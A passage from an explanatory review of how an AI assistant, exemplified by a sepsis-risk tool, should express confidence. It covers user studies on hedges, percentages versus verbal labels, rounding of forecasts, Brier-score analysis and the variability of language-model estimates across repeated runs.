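A range in brackets can also mislead. If the sepsis assistant writes "unlikely (10–40%)", the range only defines the word, but a clinician could reasonably read it as the uncertainty about this patient's risk and conclude that the risk might be 40%. Mandel and Irwin recommend giving a figure or a range for the event itself and dropping the official phrase. An assistant that has calculated 12% can simply report that figure. If its designers want to keep a word, "unlikely (12%)" at least gives the estimate for this patient instead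 of a definition.

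## How people respond to an AI's stated confidence

Studies of how people respond to an AI's stated confidence measure four outcomes, and a display that improves one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. For example, a clinician can correctly understand an assistant's estimate of a "12% chance of sepsis" and still ignore it.

| Outcome | In the sepsis case | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
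| Understanding | Does the clinician know how likely the assistant is to be right? | People's estimates of that chance, compared with actual accuracy |
| Trust | Does the clinician believe the assistant and want to use it? | Ratings, often from 1 to 5 |
| Reliance | Does the clinician act on the advice or check it first? | Agreement with the AI, link clicks, web searches |
| Decision accuracy | Does the clinician make the right call? | Share of final answers that are right |

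More trust and reliance help only when the AI is right. A study that reports higher trust therefore shows a benefit only if people also trusted right answers more than wrong ones.

### Percentages, labels and first impressions

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight US chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs for displaying a chatbot's confidence in a medical answer. Most preferred percentages such as 85% to labels such as "high", because percentages seemed more exact. Others called percentages vague because nothing explained how the chatbot had calculated them.

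The interviewees also disagreed about what a percentage measured. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during a single interview. These differences could affect whether people check an answer, since someone who reads "85% confident" as "already checked" has little reason to check again. There were only eight interviewees, all young, so the interviews don't show how common each reading is.

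The same researchers surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly, and 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right in some screenshots and wrong in others. Below the answer, one group saw a "high" or "low" confidence label and another saw a confidence of 85% or 30%. Other groups saw a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or nothing extra. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether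 the answer was right, and rated it again.

People reported slightly more initial trust when they saw labels than when they saw percentages (d = 0.13, or 0.13 standard deviations). Assuming roughly bell-shaped ratings, a random person who saw a label would report more trust than a random person who saw a percentage only about 54% of the time. Neither format differed significantly from showing no confidence level at all. Once people knew whether the answer was right, trust no longer differed significantly between formats, but it was far higher when the answer was right than when it was wrong (d = 1.94).

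The verbal labels' small advantage could come from the particular percentages used. One interviewee wanted 100% confidence for a question about health, so 85% might disappoint a reader who would be satisfied with "high confidence".

The formats did little to make people believe confident answers more than doubtful ones. Across the four displays that conveyed confidence, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers 3.62, and this gap didn't differ significantly between displays. Low-confidence answers still scored well above the middle of the scale, although 30% confidence, taken literally, means an answer is probably wrong. People weren't good at spotting errors on their own either. They rated right answers 3.78 and wrong answers 3.63, even though the wrong answer about the blood-pressure drug gave a starting dose five times too high.

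The experiment is good evidence that format has a small effect on first impressions, but it doesn't show how format affects reliance or decisions. Each participant saw a single screenshot and made no decision, so they had little reason to think about the confidence display. They also gave their second ratings just after learning the correct answer, which is much stronger evidence than any confidence figure. Chatbot users, by contrast, often never find out whether an answer was right. Those who do may find out over hundreds of answers, which gives them a chance to learn how often answers marked "85%" are right.

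The paper reports no significant interaction between topic and confidence level, so its tests don't support its suggestion that confidence displays work less well for medical questions.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, measured decisions by asking 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight, and everyone could search the web. For one group, half the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

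| | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Right answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
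| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. They also made people less willing to use the system, so trust fell as decision accuracy rose. The effects of impersonal hedges on agreement and accuracy were smaller and not statistically significant.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the first-person wording worked better, but the evidence for this is thin. The two hedged groups differed significantly only in their willingness to use the AI. When the researchers compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, the impersonal hedge lowered agreement more (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than the first-person hedge did (from 79.5% to 73.4%).

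Hedges placed at random carried no information about which answers were wrong, but they probably improved accuracy because the AI was so unreliable. People without it got 74.2% right, so anything that made users more cautious was likely to help. With first-person hedges, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers, compared with 23% of unhedged ones.

The same hedges could do harm if the AI were better. An impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy by 15.2 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 when the AI was right. If $a$ is the share of answers the AI gets right, and people would react the same way to a better AI, the average change on hedged answers is:

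$$15.2(1 - a) - 11.7a$$

Adding impersonal hedges to an AI's answers at random improves accuracy on those answers only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, the hedges would lower accuracy on those answers by about 9 points. For first-person hedges, the threshold is roughly 70%. A sepsis assistant that hedges every answer to be safe could therefore make a hospital's decisions worse.

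### The gap between the model's confidence and the reader's

A model may have useful information about its own accuracy that never reaches the reader. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this loss in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Across their experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, with the model's explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

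The models' token-probability confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while readers' estimates, based on the models' ordinary explanations, reached only 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, readers were also too confident in the answers overall.

The researchers then varied the explanations. Some began with "I am sure", some with "I am somewhat sure" and some with "I am not sure", and readers adjusted their confidence in the right direction each time. But readers also trusted long explanations (typically 115 words for GPT-3.5) more than short ones (34 words), and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is A". The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. An assistant that follows "I'm not sure this is sepsis"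 with three fluent paragraphs may therefore weaken its own warning.

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether better-matched wording would help by analyzing only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. For these responses, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, but the readers' own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

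This happened because the readers had no better source of answers than the AI. They chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right 39% of the time on the same questions. Recognising a doubtful answer improves a decision only if the reader has some other way to find the right one. For example, people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues could search the web, and a clinician can order a blood test.

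The models in this study are several generations old, so the size of the gap has probably changed. The effect of length may have changed less, because it depends on how people read.

### When confidence matches the answer

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when an AI's confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer.

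The AI answered ten of the 20 puzzles correctly. Its confidence label matched its accuracy on eight puzzles (high when it was right or low when it was wrong), was misleading on seven (low when it was right or high when it was wrong), and was medium on five. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with matching labels, but by only 2 after advice with misleading ones.

The paper calls the matching labels "calibrated", but the matching group contained no confident mistakes. A calibrated system can still be wrong on 20% of its high-confidence answers. The 20-point gain is therefore closer to what people would get from an AI whose confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, and real systems fall well short of that. Every participant also saw both matching and misleading labels from the same AI, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat a system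 whose confidence was consistently reliable, or consistently unreliable, once they had time to notice.

A large part of the problem was that people doubted right advice. The paper's measure of rejecting right advice was about twelve times as high with misleading labels as with matching ones (6.29 against 0.54), while its measure of accepting wrong advice was about three times as high (0.46 against 0.14). People in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone, so people seldom had a right answer that wrong advice could replace.

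Caution may protect a chatbot's reputation, but if the AI knows more than its user, unnecessary doubt makes the user reject good answers. This complicates Warren and colleagues' suggestion that cautious confidence displays may be preferable because people lose so much trust after a confident mistake.

Fregosi and colleagues used only verbal labels, so their results can't show whether percentages would have worked better or worse. They avoided percentages because people disagree about what counts as high confidence, and one earlier study had treated 75% as high while another had treated it as medium.

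Another experiment kept the hedges the same but changed which answers received them. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle task in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks one out of 24. Most participants couldn't see which piece the AI had picked, so they had to judge from its message whether to accept the move.

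People who saw the AI's usual messages accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Another group saw messages that also included a precise description of the piece, and a hedge whenever the move was wrong. This group accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. The descriptions account for some of this improvement, and the hedges added to it.

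A real AI can't hedge only its wrong moves, because it can't reliably identify them, so the researchers also tested hedges placed where the AI's own uncertainty was highest. That uncertainty was barely better than chance at identifying errors (AUROC of about 0.55), and people who followed these hedges made no better decisions. The experiment is good evidence that even a well-worded hedge is of little use when it is attached to the wrong moves. However, participants judged recordings and their choices had no consequences, so people in a live task might behave differently.

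### Probabilities compared with explanations

An AI can also give reasons for its answer and let users judge them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared this with showing a probability for each possible answer, using questions selected so that the AI was right 60% of the time.

On abstract visual puzzles, people got 24.6% right alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI's answer. Adding probabilities produced the highest score, but the differences between types of AI support weren't significant. On logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, explanations written by ChatGPT-5 did much better:

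| What people saw with LSAT questions | Right answers | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

A reader can check each step of a verbal argument and may find the flaw, while a probability only shows how likely a flaw is. How much this helps probably depends on whether the reader can follow the reasoning. In a separate test of 27 people by the same researchers, explanations of answers to visual puzzles made people more confident but no more accurate. Each group in the main comparisons had only 20 people, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger study.

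Software can use an AI's probabilities without people having to interpret them. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers to the visual puzzles would have been if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when people saw the same probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers calculated this from existing responses, so it needs a fresh test. But a hospital could get some of the benefit of exact probabilities by letting software use them to decide which cases need a clinician's closer attention.

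### Marking doubt on words, arguments or whole answers

A single confidence number can hide that some parts of an answer are less certain than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions similar to those in the study by Kim and colleagues. One group saw a single uncertainty number for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a number for each argument. A third saw the answer with its least certain words in darker red.

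| Display | Same answer as the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more, although a warning should reduce agreement if half the answers are wrong. This is possibly because a fluent answer contains many predictable words, so readers see a lot of unshaded text and feel reassured. The shading is also based on token probabilities, which can be high even for a false claim.

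The argument diagram led people to check less. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when they saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were also less confident in their own answers. They may have felt that the checking had already been done, much like the interviewee who thought high confidence meant the chatbot had verified its answer.

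None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The model's uncertainty estimates may have been too poor to help, since the researchers deliberately used current methods, which are often overconfident. The three displays also differed in their method of estimating uncertainty as well as their level of detail, and the diagram rearranged the answer into a claim with arguments for and against it. Villavicencio and colleagues therefore show that these designs change behaviour in different ways, but not that the level of detail causes the differences.

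### Words against numbers in paid decisions

None of these experiments presents the same confidence level in words or in numbers and then records a decision with consequences. *Words or Numbers?* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025) did this with lottery tickets instead of AI advice. The 200 UK participants received five tickets in turn, each paying either 200 pence or nothing. Half saw the chance of winning as a number (1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 99%). The others saw a phrase from the IPCC's scale, such as "unlikely" for 25% or "likely" for 75%.

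People named the lowest price at which they would sell each ticket. The computer then made a random offer between 0 and 200 pence. If the offer was above their price, they sold the ticket for that amount, and otherwise they kept it. This rewards people for naming the price they really consider fair, because they may miss a good offer if they ask for too much, and may have to sell for less than the ticket is worth to them if they ask for too little.

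At medium to high chances of winning, people who read the chance in words named lower prices for a ticket than people who read it as a number. The difference remained when Bodenberger and Thommes looked only at people who had translated the phrases into the intended numbers, so misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. They attribute the rest to ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds that Ellsberg described. People who guess that "likely" means 75% still can't be sure that the writer meant 75%, so they seem to value the ticket less.

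The second result is less certain than the first. Participants got their format at random, but the second result covers only those who translated the phrases correctly, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. They also gave their translations after setting their prices. If the effect carries over to medicine, patients might value a treatment less when an assistant calls it "likely" to work than when the assistant gives it a 75% chance, even if they take both to mean the same thing.

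*Are numerical or verbal explanations of AI the key to appropriate user reliance?* (Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes, 2025) compared certainty figures with explanations of the kind a language model writes. Because the verbal version adds reasons as well as changing the format, as in the LSAT experiment, the study can't isolate the effect of writing "likely" instead of "75%".

### Clinicians and other users

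Most participants in these studies were members of the public who knew little about the questions, and they usually followed the AI. Specialists can behave very differently. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who started with a wrong diagnosis switched to the AI's correct advice only 10% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time. Their main problem was ignoring good advice, which could get worse with a display that only makes people more cautious about trusting the AI.

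Showing specialists the AI's confidence may not change much by itself. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians who were shown the AI's certainty rated confidence in their own diagnoses at 7.82 on average when it was confident and 7.69 when it was uncertain. When they couldn't see its certainty, the averages were 7.54 and 7.47, respectively. These ratings measure only confidence, so a clinician's decision could change even if the rating barely did.

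Few studies have directly compared verbal and numeric confidence among clinicians. Fregosi and colleagues cite one from 2015, by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, on how the way confidence is disclosed affects clinicians' reliance, but it predates today's language models. There seems to be no experiment in which clinicians see a language model's confidence in either words or numbers and then decide whether to treat, wait or order a test. A fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) offers a similar choice between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, but it varies the type of explanation rather than the format of the confidence.

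For members of the public, the choice between numbers and words slightly changes first impressions of a chatbot, affects how much people check, and can lower the value they place on an uncertain prospect. But experiments with puzzles suggest that better decisions depend mainly on whether confidence is high for right answers and low for wrong ones, which is a matter of discrimination more than calibration. People in those experiments saw the same kinds of labels and hedges throughout, and benefited much more when the wording matched whether the answer was right. If a model's confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, expressing it as "80%" or "likely" can't correct that.

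There is too little evidence to favour either numbers or words for clinicians. A hospital could compare the two by showing its assistant's estimates as numbers on some wards and as words on others, then measuring how often clinicians followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. Asking clinicians which format they trust more would be easier, but it wouldn't show which one helps them tell right advice from wrong.

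## How much precision is justified

An estimate of 12% is falsely precise if the evidence behind it can't distinguish 12% from 10%. A hospital can check an AI assistant's precision using records from many patients, since a single case isn't enough. It scores the assistant's past estimates against the patients' actual outcomes, then rounds the estimates and scores them again. If rounding makes the score worse, the removed digits carried information.

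### The rounding test

Suppose the assistant gave 1,000 patients a risk of 8% and another 1,000 a risk of 12%, and the hospital rounds both figures to 10%. The effect on the Brier score depends on how many patients in each group had sepsis:

| Sepsis cases in the 8% group | Sepsis cases in the 12% group | Brier score as stated | Brier score after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 120 | 0.0896 | 0.0900 |
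| 100 | 100 | 0.0904 | 0.0900 |

Rounding does harm in the first row, where the digits were informative, but helps in the second, where the assistant drew a distinction that didn't exist.

The Brier score has three components, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives for forecasts that fall into groups:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

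Reliability is a penalty for poor calibration. It is the average of $(s - f)^2$, where $s$ is the probability stated for a group and $f$ is how often the event happened in that group. Resolution is a credit for sorting cases into groups in which the event happens at different rates. It is the average of $(f - m)^2$, where $m$ is how often the event happened overall. Both averages weight each group by its share of the forecasts. Uncertainty is $m(1 - m)$, which the forecaster can't change.

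Rounding merges groups of forecasts, so it can lower resolution but never raise it. It can move reliability in either direction, so a change in score after rounding is easy to misread. If an overconfident forecaster says 0% too often, rounding those forecasts up to 7% may improve the score even though the lost digits held information. A fairer test corrects the calibration before rounding.

niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, describes an imaginary forecaster, Omar, who gives figures such as 24.566% although events he puts at 5% and 15% happen equally often. Most of his digits are noise. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Precision of sets of forecasts* objects that Omar can't be like this across the whole scale. If his 25% forecasts come true more often than his 5% ones, then his 15% forecasts must differ from at least one of those groups, though he may have too few forecasts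 for anyone to notice.

There are usually too few forecasts to tell whether small differences between probabilities are meaningful. A hospital would need about 9,000 patients at each figure to show, with a gap of two standard errors, that patients given a 13% risk of sepsis have it more often than those given a 12% risk. If a test finds that rounding the forecasts doesn't make them less accurate, it may only be because there was too little data to detect a loss.

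A precise figure can also be biased. If 16% of patients given an 8% risk of sepsis had it, and 24% of those given a 12% risk, every estimate would be half what it should be, but the digits would still be informative and the hospital could double them. A figure may also be noisy, meaning it changes when someone asks the same question again. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) separates these faults by splitting changes in a model's Brier score into bias, information and noise. Models trained with different rewards improved by similar amounts overall, but a reward based on the Brier score mostly added information, while one based on the logarithmic score reduced noise the most.

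### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

The largest test of rounding is in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), which analysed 888,328 human forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. The project competed in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, a total of 1,832 people gave percentages for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

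The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bins and moved each forecast to the middle of its bin. Two bins correspond to phrases such as "we judge", which convey only that something is probably true. Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to the official probability words. For each question, the researchers then calculated how much the group's Brier score had risen. These are the median increases:

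| Forecasters | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins | ODNI's seven terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 22.1% | 7.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Untrained, working alone | 9.9% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Trained, working in groups | 30.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Superforecasters | 141.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% | 1.7% |

Rounding reduced accuracy most for superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, because their forecasts were the most accurate to begin with. Rounding to ODNI's terms reduced their accuracy much less than rounding to seven equal bins, probably because ODNI's scale has narrow bands at both ends, where good forecasters make many of their forecasts.

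Rounding also reduced accuracy most at the ends of the scale. When superforecasters gave an event a chance of 14% or less, rounding into seven equal bins raised their Brier score by a median of 32.2%. For forecasts near 50%, the increase was 1.0%.

Part of this difference is arithmetic. An honest forecast of 2% has an expected Brier score of 0.0196, and moving it to 7% adds 0.0025, or 13%. Moving an honest 45% to 50% also adds 0.0025, but that is only 1% of its expected score of 0.2475. Percentage losses therefore look largest where the original scores were best. But the shift from 2% to 7% is also larger in a more important sense, because it nearly quadruples the odds, while the shift from 45% to 50% raises them by about a fifth. For this reason, niplav argues for measuring precision in log-odds, where 96% and 99.99999% are far apart.

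Less skilled forecasters didn't clearly benefit from fine distinctions at the extremes. Across all forecasters in the tournament, rounding the most extreme forecasts made scores worse on average but improved the median score by 0.5%. Rounding an overconfident 0% up to 7% protects a forecaster from a large penalty if the event happens.

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins into which each person's forecasts could be rounded without a detectable loss of accuracy. The average for superforecasters was 11.3, and the study's regression implies about four for a typical forecaster outside that group. The number was higher for people who had an hour's training in probability or worked in teams. Education and skill with numbers made no difference once the researchers accounted for overall accuracy. These counts are probably too low, because the test was more likely to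 detect a loss for people who made more forecasts.

About three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five, so the study provides little evidence about the last digit of a figure like 12%. It also couldn't show how the same people would have answered if the tournament had asked for words instead of numbers.

### What a misread word costs

In the tournament study, using a word instead of a number reduces accuracy only by rounding the estimate to the middle of the word's range, but readers often take the word to mean something else. Suppose the assistant estimates a 6% risk of sepsis and reports it as "unlikely", and the clinician reads that as 20%. If 6% is right, the expected Brier score worsens by (0.20 − 0.06)² = 0.0196, from 0.0564 to 0.0760.

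The misreading also puts the estimate above the 10% treatment threshold, so the clinician treats. With the losses used throughout, 9 units for a missed case and 1 for needless treatment, the expected loss at a probability of 6% is 9 × 0.06 = 0.54 without treatment and 1 × 0.94 = 0.94 with it. Treating therefore adds 0.40 to the expected loss. Among 1,000 such patients, the clinician would treat 940 needlessly to catch 60 cases.

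The loss in the Brier score is a poor guide to the loss from the decision:

| Correct estimate | Figure the clinician acts on | Rise in Brier score | Extra cost of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 20% | 0.0196 | 0.40 |
| 6% | 5% | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 12% | 9% | 0.0009 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.0400 | 0 |

A three-point error near the treatment threshold changes the clinician's decision, but the largest error in the table does not, because the clinician would treat at either 60% or 80%.

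A hospital can use this to work out how much rounding is acceptable. With these values, the loss from a wrong choice is ten times the distance between the patient's risk and the threshold. Rounding to the nearest five points moves an estimate by at most 2.5 points, so the loss from rounding is at most 0.25 units. Rounding to the nearest whole point reduces that maximum to 0.05 units. Software can avoid this loss entirely by comparing the unrounded estimate with the threshold and rounding only what it displays.

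### Whether numbers create an illusion of rigour

Many people have since repeated the complaint of Kent's colleague about "a bogus precision". Friedman and colleagues quote the US National Intelligence Council as saying in 2007 that numeric ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". If numbers do create an illusion of rigor, people who receive them should tend to act more boldly and feel less need for further information.

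Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, found the opposite among national security professionals. An earlier version, *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words* (2016), describes the experiments in detail. Participants read about a risky action, such as a hostage rescue in Syria, with its uncertainties given either as official probability words or as percentages. They then rated their support for acting, and for waiting to learn more, on seven-point scales. These are the differences between people who saw numbers and people who saw words:

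| Sample | Support for acting | Support for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials, three scenarios | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.32 |
| 199 officials, one scenario | −0.81 | +0.97 |
| About 1,460 members of the public, three scenarios | −0.43 | +0.38 |

Numbers had no consistent effect on how confident people felt in their judgments. This is good evidence against the fear that percentages make readers reckless, but weaker evidence that numbers make readers more careful, because the two groups may have had different probabilities in mind. The numeric version replaced "very likely" with 80% and "likely" with 65%, but people read those phrases as about 85% and 69% in the averages Mosteller and Youtz collected, so some of the drop in support may be a response to slightly lower probabilities.

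In a second experiment, however, people who estimated probabilities in numbers were less accurate than those who used words. Officials and members of the public answered 40 questions about foreign policy. After the researchers converted all the answers to a common scale, the Brier scores of those who had used numbers were 13% worse among officials and 11% worse among the public. People using numbers also made extreme judgments much more often, choosing a figure in the lowest band more than three times as often as the other group chose the matching word, "remote".

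The size of the gap depends on how words are converted to numbers. With Mosteller and Youtz's averages, it shrank to 9% for officials and 5% for the public. The gap also came mostly from the worst estimators. Among people who scored better than the median, members of the public showed no gap, and officials showed only a small one that could be due to chance.

These results are consistent with the tournament study. Rounding a skilled forecaster's percentage loses information, but asking an unskilled person for a percentage can produce an overconfident answer. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser think training can fix this overconfidence, and the tournament's experienced forecasters were, if anything, slightly underconfident.

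### Stating how far an estimate could move

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis argues against the common practice of rounding a figure to show that it is a guess. Someone whose best guess is 12% should say 12%, and then say how resilient the estimate is, meaning how little it would be likely to change with more work. Lewis's example is a 12% chance of famine in South Sudan, with a note that five more hours of research would probably shift it by 6 points.

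Rounding 12% to 10% introduces an error of one-sixth, which carries through any later multiplication. Readers also can't tell from a rounded figure whether it is a guess, since a precise estimate can also be 10%.

Lewis considers the objection that ordinary forecasters' extra digits are worthless, because tests find that superforecasters lose a significant amount of accuracy when their forecasts are rounded to the nearest ten points, but other people don't. Lewis answers that the loss for other people is probably too small to detect. A forecaster who can't reliably tell 42% from 43% may still lean the right way slightly more often than not. For example, someone torn between 10% and 15% may say 12% because 10% seems a bit more likely, and rounding removes that information.

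The other reply is that the gain is too small to matter, and a decision that depends on whether the estimate is 10% or 12% is too fragile to take seriously. Lewis answers that such a decision is a good reason to improve the estimate, and that if there is no time to do so, the unrounded figure is still the better basis. Lewis accepts that people don't need this much precision when estimating, for example, when a friend will be back from town.

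On the opposing view, vague evidence calls for a vague statement. Joyce, for example, recommends imprecise credences when the evidence is unspecific. An exact figure may have no clear basis, and adding that it could change a lot doesn't supply one. An estimate of how much it could change is also a number, and can be as falsely precise as the first. A busy reader may also remember a figure such as 12% and forget the caveat.

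An advantage of Lewis's proposal is that the hospital can check it, by recording how far estimates move when the assistant writes that they will move by about 6 points. The proposal also fits the sepsis case, because the assistant knows which test comes next. It could write, "12%; a positive blood test would raise this to 52%, and a negative one would lower it to 3%." That gives the clinician a figure to compare with the threshold and a reason to order the test. A range of "between 5% and 20%" shows that the evidence is thin, but not what would improve it. The range is the more honest report only when the assistant has no basis for choosing any figure within it.

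### How much AI estimates change when asked again

A language model can give a different figure each time it answers the same question, and several recent studies measured this variation. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models for the chance that each of 150 large cancer-drug trials would run to completion. Six identical requests per trial produced forecasts with a typical standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Forecasts may vary more on new questions, since Fezzi also found that the models recognised many of the trials and recalled how some had ended.

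Systems that search for evidence before each forecast seem to vary more. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran a system built on GPT-5.4 five times on 50 prediction-market questions and found an average standard deviation of 4.1 points. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), results from a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, differed by an average of 6 points between two runs, even though each run took the median of five forecasts.

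Summary figures can make the variation between repeated estimates sound negligible. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a model for three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that about 96% of the variance was between responses rather than between repeated forecasts for the same response. If an assistant's estimates had the same split and a standard deviation of 20 points across patients, repeated estimates for the same patient would still have a standard deviation of about 4 points.

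That is enough to change a decision. Suppose the assistant's estimates for a patient average 12%, and that repeated runs vary independently in a bell-shaped pattern:

| Standard deviation of one run | Runs averaged | Chance of a figure below the 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 | 16% |
| 4 points | 1 | 31% |
| 4 points | 4 | 16% |
| 4 points | 16 | 2% |

The last digit of a probability from a single run is mostly noise, but rounding doesn't remove it. A random error with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, and rounding to the nearest five points adds about another 0.0002. Averaging several runs does reduce the error, which is why *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combines independent runs. It also warns that ignoring variation between runs can undermine a study's conclusions.

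A method that takes less computation is to average all the figures the model could have written, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) used this method and kept the differences between runs within 1%.

A forecast can be consistent across runs and still be wrong. In Fezzi's main set of 675 trials, 75.4% ran to completion, but Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts averaged 65.8%. That bias is nearly five times the typical variation between runs, and averaging repeated runs would not remove it. Platt scaling, the correction described earlier, removed it by comparing the forecasts with known outcomes. It lowered Claude's ECE from 0.096 to 0.026 and its Brier score from 0.101 to 0.091.

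DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a worse problem, even though its answers typically varied by only about 2 points. It answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and its answer switched between those extremes for about a fifth of the trials that Fezzi repeated. Its Brier score of 0.223 was worse than the 0.193 of a constant forecast. Platt scaling lowered the model's score to 0.148, mainly by making its forecasts less extreme.

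### What rounding does to AI estimates

No published study seems to have tested a large set of AI forecasts the way Friedman and colleagues tested people's. The closest work examines what is lost when a model rounds its own confidence. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label film-review sentences as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model used only eight different percentages, and it gave 95% more than half the time.

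Suppose a company wants to accept the model's labels only when they are reliable and send the rest to a person. It could get 97.9% accuracy by sending 23.6% of the sentences for review. To reach 98%, it would have to send 39.7%, because the model never wrote a confidence percentage between the cut-offs that give those two review rates.

The researchers recovered finer values from the probabilities behind each digit:

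$$\text{confidence} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units digit} = d)$$

If the model writes "95" but gave the tens digit an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, and was certain of the 5, the weighted average is 93%. Using these averages, the company could reach 98% accuracy by sending 28.1% of the sentences for review. Across four sets of questions, AUROC rose slightly, from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE hardly changed. The digits the model had rounded away held some information about which answers were more likely to be correct, but didn't improve its calibration.

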